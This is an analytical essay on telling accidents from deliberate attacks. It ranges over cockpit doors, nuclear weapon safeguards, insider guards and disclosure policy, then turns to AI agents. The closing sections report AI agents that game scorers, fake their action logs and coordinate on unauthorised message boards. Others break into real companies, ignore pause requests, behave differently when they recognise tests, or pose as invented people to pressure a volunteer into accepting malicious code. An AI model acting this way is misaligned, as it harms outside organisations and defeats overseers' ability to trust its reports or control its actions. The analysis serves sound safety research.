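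Severe punishment sometimes deters as well. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), estimated that the law reduced felony arrests in this group by 17 to 20 percent, which is a small effect for such a large increase in punishment.

A later review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), reached a conclusion similar to Nagin's. They found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better legal jobs, and far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences. In the deterrence condition, a better job raises the value of not attacking.

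The condition alone does not explain why certainty matters more than severity. A 5 percent chance of ten years in prison and a 10 percent chance of five years both average half a year. But many offenders care little about their distant future, so the last five years of a ten-year sentence may add little to their fear. Many also don't know what the sentence would be, but they can see a police officer on the corner. The officer may also stop a theft, so part of what researchers count as certainty of punishment is denial.

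These results apply less well to a spy or a terrorist who is willing to go to prison or die to succeed. Against such people, the defender has to rely mainly on denial and on catching them before they finish.

### Attackers who need many attempts

Even a small chance of detection can expose an attacker who has to keep trying. Suppose the police detect 5 percent of attempts and stop anyone they detect. If attempts are independent, the share of attackers still undetected after n attempts is 0.95^n.

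| Attempts | Share of attackers still undetected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 60 | 5% |

This helps against burglars and fraudsters, who must commit many crimes to make a living. It helps much less against someone who needs only one attempt, because 95 percent of such attackers will complete it undetected. The calculation also leaves out the harm attackers do before the police detect them. A city can survive 30 burglaries before it catches the burglar, but it may not survive one nuclear explosion.

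A single attack may still give the defender several chances to detect it. A group planning a bombing might have to recruit members, buy chemicals, test a device and visit the target. If preparation takes ten steps and each carries an independent 5 percent risk of detection, the police have about a 40 percent chance of discovering the group before the attack. They lose most of that advantage if the attacker already has what he needs, as an employee with keys to the building might.

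The assumption of independence can fail badly if some attackers are better than others. Suppose half the attackers are careless and half are careful, and the police detect 10 percent of the careless attackers' attempts and none of the careful ones'. The police will detect 5 percent of first attempts, as before. But after 60 attempts each, they will have caught nearly all the careless attackers and none of the careful ones. They will then make almost no arrests, although half the original attackers are still active.

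## Measures that stop one kind of actor and help the other

A defender who can neither deter a careful attacker nor catch him in time has to keep him out. But a barrier that keeps out attackers can also keep out people who come to help, and a rule that brings in more people to catch mistakes also gives more people a chance to do harm. Airlines, armed forces and nuclear plants have all had to weigh the risk of attack against the risk of error.

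### The locked cockpit

After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that resist bullets and force. Manufacturers also had to plan for a pilot who falls ill while alone at the controls. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official French investigation of the Germanwings crash, explains how the Airbus A320's door allows for both. A flight attendant can type an emergency code on a keypad outside the cockpit. A buzzer then sounds inside for 15 seconds, and if nobody responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. Because a hijacker might force an attendant to reveal the code, a pilot can refuse entry with a switch that disables the keypad for five minutes, and can use the switch repeatedly.

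The emergency code for a cockpit door lets the crew in if the pilot inside has fainted, but a pilot who wants to keep them out can block the code with a switch.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend. He kept the door locked while people outside called, knocked and finally struck it. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The investigators concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately and had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, which he had hidden from his employer.

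BEA found that the people who wrote the rules after 2001 had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," it concluded. There had been a warning in November 2013, when an airliner from Mozambique crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. Its captain was alone in the cockpit, and the recorder picked up someone trying to get in. But a locked door can also help when a pilot becomes the danger. In March 2012, a JetBlue captain who had become incoherent left the cockpit and tried to use his code to get back in. Passengers restrained him, and the co-pilot landed safely with help from an off-duty captain.

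Investigators considered a fingerprint reader, a key that a pilot would carry when leaving the cockpit, and a cockpit door placed behind the toilet so that pilots would not have to leave the secure area. They decided that each would weaken security or cost more for little gain. For instance, a hijacker could take the key from the pilot. They judged hijacking to be the greater threat and did not recommend changing the door.

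As a compromise, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) temporarily recommended keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. It issued the recommendation, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), three days after the crash. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in. The attendant can open the door if the remaining pilot collapses, and the attendant's presence may discourage the pilot from doing harm. A second person does not guarantee safety, since captains deliberately crashed airliners in 1982 and 1994 with a second pilot beside them.

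Many pilots disliked the rule. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports 3,784 replies, 86 percent of them from individual pilots. The agency therefore also analysed a more balanced group of 268, in which 81 thought the rule was effective and appropriate and 165 disagreed. In July 2016 the agency left the choice to each airline, and in April 2017 German airlines dropped the rule. Their trade association complained of the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", according to the Associated Press (2017).

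On 18 May 2026, EASA restored the recommendation in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), though it is still not binding. The agency says experience in the United States, China, Japan and elsewhere shows that the rule has not created risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. It also cites cases of illness, including a 2024 Lufthansa flight on which the co-pilot lost consciousness while alone, leaving the aircraft on autopilot and unmonitored for about ten minutes.

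Deliberate crashes are too rare for the survey or later experience to show how many the rule prevents. The strongest reason for the rule is that it helps when a pilot suddenly falls ill, which is more common. Protection against a suicidal pilot is an added benefit. To limit the rule's drawbacks, EASA advises airlines to choose attendants with more than a year's experience, train them for the task, keep them out of the pilots' seats and open the door as briefly as possible.

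Medical rules involve a similar conflict. Grounding pilots with a serious mental illness protects passengers if the pilots report it, but it also gives them a reason to hide it. The Germanwings co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against a long-term loss of income. BEA recommended reducing the financial harm of losing a licence, offering support from other pilots and giving doctors clearer rules on when to break confidentiality. It warned that adopting only some of these measures could do harm. For example, if doctors reported more patients but grounded pilots still lost their incomes, more pilots might avoid doctors.

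### Weapons that must always and never work

*Guarding the Guardians* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Feaver, describes what he called the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a proper order, and never to work otherwise. A weapon that a crew can fire within minutes is easier to fire by mistake or without permission, but adding many safeguards may make it unusable when its owner needs it.

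A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a crew from arming a nuclear weapon until a higher command sends the code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. They stop a thief or a rebellious officer, as well as a crew that has misunderstood an order. They do little to prevent an accidental explosion when a bomb falls from an aircraft or burns in a fire, so engineers have to add other devices for that.

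The lock also lets an enemy prevent retaliation by destroying the headquarters that holds the codes or cutting its communications. For that reason, the US Navy kept these locks off its missile submarines for most of the Cold War and instead required several crew members to act together to launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the air force accepted locks on its Minuteman missiles but kept the codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied ever using that code to enable the missiles.

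The other main safeguard is the two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. Guards of Russian nuclear weapons follow a three-person rule, according to Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

Simple arithmetic shows the rule's drawback. Suppose officers err independently, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing to act on a proper order and a 1 percent chance of acting without one.

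| Who must act | Chance that a proper order fails | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two officers | 2% | 0.01% |
| Either of two officers | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three officers | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two officers makes an unauthorised launch a hundred times less likely but doubles the chance that a proper order fails. Letting either officer launch does the reverse. Requiring any two of three improves both figures at the cost of a third officer's pay, so spending more can resolve some conflicts between "always" and "never". But a forged or mistaken order could deceive all three officers, and adding a fourth would not help. Officers under this rule can check that an order came from the president, but not whether he was right to give it.

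Scott Sagan thought that, over the Cold War as a whole, the American military had managed the always/never dilemma less successfully than the public believed but more successfully than it should have expected. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a blog post, quotes the passage from his book on nuclear accidents.

### When more guards make a plant less safe

After September 2001 many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could backfire. One reason is that any guard might turn out to be an insider, someone with authorised access who turns against the institution. If each guard independently has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous guard among 50 is

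1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent.

With five guards, it would be about 5 percent. An armed guard who knows the alarms and patrols can disable several safeguards at once, so he is also a source of common-cause failure.

Two of her own bodyguards shot and killed Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, on 31 October 1984. Her security chief later said that planners had reorganised her protection to stop an attack from outside and had not foreseen one from within her own house. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* notes that one of the killers was a long-standing guard and a personal favourite, while the other was new. Long service therefore proves little about loyalty. Parker's *Stanford scholar says insider threats pose security risks at nuclear facilities* reports Bunn and Sagan's finding that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose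 circumstances are known.

However, the 39 percent figure overstates the danger if one insider can do little alone. Bunn notes that a traitor among five guards fighting three attackers could decide the fight, while a traitor among twenty would probably make little difference. A larger force also has enough people to work in pairs. If the plant divides its 50 guards at random into 25 pairs, the chance that any pair consists of two dangerous guards is only about 0.25 percent. But there is about a 9 percent chance that the force contains at least two dangerous guards, who might arrange to work together. Managers therefore need to choose the pairs unpredictably and change them often.

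Sagan's second reason is shirking. A guard who knows that many others are watching may watch less carefully. The psychologist Donald Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suggests that this helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose builders had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people took part in design reviews without catching the mistake. One failure does not show that fewer reviewers would have done better, since some mistakes are hard to see.

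The effect of slackening depends on how fast it grows as guards are added. In one of Sagan's examples, described by Bunn, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each added guard lowers it by 15 percent of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming that effectiveness is each guard's independent chance of doing so.

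| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's example, the sixth guard makes the whole force worthless, which is hard to believe when facilities employ dozens of guards. In Bunn's version, extra guards soon stop helping but do little harm. Bunn adds that a larger force may improve morale. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and having more colleagues might persuade them to stay and fight. He also reports signs that hurried expansion after 2001 had overtired guards and made background checks weaker.

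No public evidence shows which curve is right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation that supported Sagan on shared causes and slackening, but not on his third reason, that people take more risks when they feel better protected. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what they imply rather than how real guards behave. Bunn sensibly proposes mock attacks to measure how forces of different sizes perform. Sagan's argument is not a reason to stop hiring guards, but it is a good reason to check new ones carefully and pair them.

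Norman adds a fourth problem, which is that the most dedicated employees will prop open a locked door with a waste basket if it slows down their work. They are optimisers who get past a defence without wishing anyone harm, but an intruder can walk through the door they leave open. A stricter lock may make this worse, so planners should find out how people do their jobs before adding one.

### What to publish

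Accident investigators publish their findings so that others can avoid the same mistakes. The Germanwings report describes in detail how the cockpit lock works, including how long a pilot can disable the keypad. Airlines need that information to judge their own procedures, but a hijacker can read it too.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the number of security findings at nuclear power plants and whether each was in the lowest grade or above it. It withholds the details of those above the lowest grade so that attackers cannot learn of a plant's weaknesses. Congress receives a fuller report. In 2025 the agency made 162 security inspections and reported 64 findings, 48 percent fewer than the year before. It attributes the fall largely to fewer problems in areas like cybersecurity and access control and to a change in its inspection methods, but outsiders cannot tell how much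 of the fall reflects better security.

Publishing a weakness leaves fewer sites exposed on average than keeping it secret when the share of sites left unrepaired is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the weakness anyway. Suppose 1,000 sites share a weakness that attackers have a 20 percent chance of discovering themselves. If nobody tells the sites, an average of 200 are open to an informed attacker. If someone publishes the weakness, attackers certainly know about it, but if 90 percent of the sites repair it in time, only 100 remain open and publication is better. If only half can repair it in time, 500 remain open and secrecy is better.

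Warning only the sites' managers would be better still. If 90 percent of them made the repair and nothing leaked, an average of 20 sites would be open to an informed attacker. A private warning is feasible for the few dozen nuclear plants in the United States, where the government can vet the managers, but it is impossible for a program that runs on millions of computers, because nobody can warn all the owners without also warning the attackers.

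Computer security experts favour openness about how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but not a whole system. Openness also lets outsiders find flaws before an enemy does. The US government chose its current encryption standard, AES, after publishing 15 candidate designs and inviting experts to attack them. The maker of a chip used in London's Oyster travel cards kept the chip's cipher secret. Researchers worked it out anyway, and in 2008 a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed how to clone the cards.

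The usual compromise for software is coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it a set time, often 90 days, to write a fix, and then publishes. This helps only people who install the fix. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many hospitals had not installed it. Secrecy had also failed in that case. The US National Security Agency had reportedly kept the flaw to itself for spying until someone stole its tools and released them.

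A nuclear plant has more reason for secrecy than a software maker, because rebuilding a wall may take months. But it can publish what it has repaired, and a regulator that withholds the details should let independent experts with security clearance check its work. States also have to decide what to share with each other and what to keep secret. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan suggests that the United States might share designs for safer weapons and storage with new nuclear states, provided the designs did not make the weapons readier to use. He expects those states to resist detailed talks for fear of revealing their weaknesses.

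### Measures that help against both

In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticide, escaped from a tank in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, whose subsidiary ran the plant, blamed sabotage by a worker, while others blamed poor design and maintenance. A much smaller stock would have done less harm in either case, and planners could have chosen to keep less without first deciding whether sabotage or an accident was more likely.

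If a plant keeps a tenth as much of a chemical, a short delay in supply can stop production. It may also need ten times as many deliveries, each of which could end in a crash or a theft. The plant avoids these problems if it makes the chemical only as it needs it, or replaces it with something safer. Soon after September 2001, Washington's main sewage works replaced the chlorine gas it kept in rail cars with a form of bleach, which was more expensive but could not release a cloud of poison gas over the city.

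Separating safeguards keeps one event from destroying several of them. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled many safety systems because their cables ran close together. American regulators later required plants to put distance or fire barriers between the cables of duplicate systems. Separation also makes sabotage harder, because a saboteur must reach two rooms instead of one. But separate rooms take up space and cost money, and each needs its own door, alarm and guards. If the plant spreads the same number of guards over more rooms, each room may be easier to attack.

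Fast recovery limits the harm after prevention has failed. A company that keeps a spare copy of its records can restore them whether a clerk deleted them by mistake or a criminal scrambled them for ransom. The copy has to be disconnected from the main system, or the same mistake or attack may ruin both. Even if the company makes a copy every night, it can lose a day's work, and it must pay staff to practise restoring the records. A patient attacker may hide a program in the system for months, so that every recent copy contains it. The company then needs older copies too, and a thief could steal any of them. Encrypting the copies stops the thief from reading them, but if an administrator loses the key, the company can't read them either.

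## Whether AI systems fail by error or by strategy

Backups protect a company's records against both careless clerks and criminals, but the company has to know which kind of actor it faces before it decides what to publish or how far to trust a low accident rate. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are error-prone or strategic. The dispute is mostly about large language models, programs that learn to predict text and are then trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers call a model an agent when they connect it to tools so that it can run software or use websites over many steps. In 2026, agents under test by two AI companies and a British government institute attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations.

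### Telling error from strategy

A tester can give an AI agent the same task 100 times to see whether its failures repeat, which is impossible with a terrorist. An agent that loses a different file each time is probably making mistakes. If it does the same wrong thing every time, the failure must have a consistent cause, but that cause may be trivial. For example, a program that reads the American date 3/4 (March 4) as 3 April makes the same error every time without pursuing a goal.

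Failures that look different can also serve one goal. Suppose an agent copies a password in one run, switches off a log in another and asks for wider access in a third. A tester who compared only the actions would see no pattern, even though all three would give the agent more freedom to act.

The tester can also block the agent's route and watch what it does next. If the failure stops, an ordinary barrier is enough. If the agent finds another way to the same result, she has to plan for it as the council did for the route-planning program, even if nothing in the agent resembles malice.

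Concealment is another sign of strategy, because someone who has made an honest mistake usually doesn't know there is anything to hide. It matters whom the agent is hiding from, because an agent that fakes a result to fool an automatic marking program may make no effort to fool the people who run the test.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when it believes someone is watching. An error such as misreading a date does not depend on whether the agent thinks it is being watched, so a large difference in behavior is hard to explain as simple error. Researchers have to infer what an agent believes from its actions and from its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The chain of thought is useful evidence, but it can leave out the real cause of the action.

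### Reward hacking

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of a program that learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. In a recent case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the agent had questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on: "We just need solve. Fine."

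Reward hacking falls between error and strategy. The designers wrote a faulty scoring rule, and the boat does what that rule rewards. Once trained, it may go on circling even if someone removes the targets, much as WannaCry ran the same instructions on every machine. But with further training, a system can discover a new shortcut each time the designers close an old one, and a capable agent can look for one in the middle of a task. It is then an optimiser, like the tax adviser who reads each new law for a loophole. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests the genie who grants a wish to the letter.

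### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI failure is consistent and how much is erratic. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They used a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer over many runs. Variance measures how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

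error incoherence = variance / error.

The measure ranges from 0, when every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no common direction. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and four models each answer it four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 12, 12, 16, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
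| 6, 6, 14, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 11, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models in the last two rows are equally incoherent by this measure, although one makes much smaller errors than the other.

Hägele and colleagues tested models available in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For the bug fixes, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

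The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. On every task, a model's errors were more incoherent when it reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have explained this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct.

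Larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors were not always more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

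Averaging several answers reduces incoherence because scattered errors partly cancel. If bias² is 4 and variance is 16, error incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 4 and the incoherence to 0.5, and averaging 16 cuts them to 1 and 0.2. The bias remains, just as a fourth barrier does not fix a fault that all the barriers share. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini, but warned that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again.

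Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their summary for general readers, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They do not say that this makes AI safe. They still expect problems from goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and they want more research on reward hacking.

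### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*, an early criticism of the paper, objects that it slides between a technical meaning of "incoherent" and the ordinary one. Most people would call the models in the last row of the table reliable, yet they get the maximum score for incoherence. The abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the plain word "incoherence", while the paper's text uses "error-incoherence", which is harder to misread. A reader's comment under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that the measure has little to do with how effective a very capable AI would be. That is right because a model can complete far more long tasks than its predecessor while a larger share of its few remaining errors is scattered.

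For the same reason, a share of errors does not measure the probability of catastrophe. Suppose 990 of an agent's 1,000 failures are scattered accidents costing £1,000 each, and the other ten are parts of one effective plan costing £10 million each. The accidents would cost less than £1 million in total, and the plan would cost £100 million. Thirty answers per question would also seldom reveal rare conduct. A model that did something dangerous once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 3 percent chance of doing it in 30.

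*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. Comparing runs on the same question partly answers this objection, but a model may reason for longer in some runs because it is already confused. The hot mess paper contains some evidence of this, since incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers told the models to reason for longer.

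A further critique, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but says the single measure mixes problems with different causes and remedies. For example, a model that guesses when it lacks the information to answer needs a different remedy from one that forgets its instructions halfway through, even if their answers are equally scattered.

The measure also needs a known right answer. Exam questions and software checks provide one, but nobody can write down the single correct way to run a company for a month. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For open-ended answers about safety, they could measure only how much the answers varied, not how far they were from a correct one.

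More seriously for security planning, the measure can make a strategic actor look error-prone. Suppose a saboteur attacks one of ten machines in every run, picking it at random as a guard following a mixed strategy would. Score each machine 1 if he attacks it and 0 if he doesn't, so that the right result is ten zeros. Each machine's average is 0.1, so bias² is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The total error is 1, so the variance is 0.9 and error incoherence is 90 percent. If the researcher instead records only whether he attacked anything, the same conduct gives the same result in every run, and error incoherence is zero.

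None of this shows that the models of 2025 acted strategically. The experiments are good evidence that the models' mistakes on long tasks were often erratic. They are much weaker evidence about what a model does when its training rewards the wrong thing, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed the training goal and the intended goal were the same.

### Behaviour under observation

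In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a user or developer would want, and trained models to read and reason about rules against them. After this training, the o3 model's rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

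The models often wrote in their chains of thought that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. To find out whether it affected the models' behaviour, the team altered the written reasoning. The models took covert actions less often when the reasoning identified a test and more often when it did not. The team could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests.

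Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see misconduct in 1 percent of runs. In ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, the rate will be 10 percent.

This is better evidence of strategy than inconsistent answers are of error, because the team changed one thing and saw the behaviour change. It does not show a lasting plan, however. A model could have learned that some situations call for stricter behaviour without having any goal beyond the current task. The tests were also designed to provoke covert actions, so the 13 percent figure does not describe everyday use.

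### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own programs on its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Most of them used an unreleased internal research model from OpenAI.

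The fullest account of the agents' aims is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The three investigators, one of whom came from the research group Redwood Research, studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scoring program worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal answers.

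The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. That belief led to days of organised work. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the work did nothing for their scores. An investigator who asked only whether the agents had erred or schemed would miss that they had done both.

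The agents acted strategically by most signs. Hundreds of them, with different tasks, pursued one aim. Before the attack, OpenAI had rebuilt an internal service after agents caused an outage. The rebuild also erased an earlier message board, but agents soon created another. These later agents may not have been deliberately evading a defence they had seen OpenAI put up, but the outcome for OpenAI was the same. During the attack, agents whose approach failed shared the result and tried others. METR also found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and that over 90 percent of a group of 533 joined in anyway.

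Their concealment was narrower. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained faked results. The fakes METR noticed were small and easy to spot, though it could not rule out better ones. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the scorer, never people. Ryan Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that attempts to deceive humans were rare in the wider search. A typical example of the worst was a harmful software change with a misleading description.

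Ordinary reward hacking does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. Another stopped because it doubted that it should attack an outside company, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents adopted one another's goals. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical."

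There is less evidence about whether the agents would have acted differently if they were being watched. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise its systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The agents' behaviour clearly depended on the setting, but the result does not separate the effect of better instructions from the effect of believing someone was watching.

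OpenAI's own choices made the attack possible. Its tests included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Some staff had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and it believes they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. These failures explain why nothing stopped the agents, but they do not make the agents' conduct accidental. To Hugging Face, the agents were a strategic adversary, even though they were only trying to score better on a test.

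METR's conclusion about motive is well supported for the week studied, since it rests on both what the agents wrote and what they did, but it is a weaker guide to the model's general character. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI set the period to be studied, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had to rely heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, although agents using that model had carried out roughly 5 percent of the activity. Several readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* online thought these terms were too restrictive for the inquiry to count as independent.

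### Agents that took real companies for part of a game

The OpenAI case led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests had left the internet accessible.

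The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
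| Internal research model | 1 | Searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is convincing for the research model, because it was doing what the test asked, held a false belief Anthropic had given it, and stopped once it corrected the belief.

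The other two are harder to excuse. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that the scene was staged. The error was convenient because it allowed the task to continue. If such misjudgements were random, some models would also mistake simulations for reality and stop unnecessarily. Anthropic's review could not show how often that happens, because it looked for runs in which a model had reached real systems.

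Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic says the models that continued after such a discovery assumed the target was part of the challenge, but it describes Opus 4.7 reasoning that way in only two of the four runs. None of the runs provides good evidence that the model hid its actions from Anthropic or acted differently because it thought somebody was watching. Its behaviour looks less like scheming than like carrying on with a task despite knowing it had the wrong target.

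Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is not the chance that a model would exploit such an opening, because most of the runs may not have had the same fault. Anthropic also accepts blame for its part. It and its supplier could have checked the connections and monitored the tests as they ran, and stating more clearly which systems were off limits might have prevented the attacks.

The models Apollo Research tested behaved better when they recognised a test of their honesty. Mythos 5, by contrast, did more harm because it thought it was in a test where the assignment was to break into computers. A tester therefore needs to know what kind of test a model believes it is taking.

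### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes their review of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

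Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). The gap suggests a difference between the models but probably exaggerates it. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project, then invented several people and used these false identities to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest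 example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

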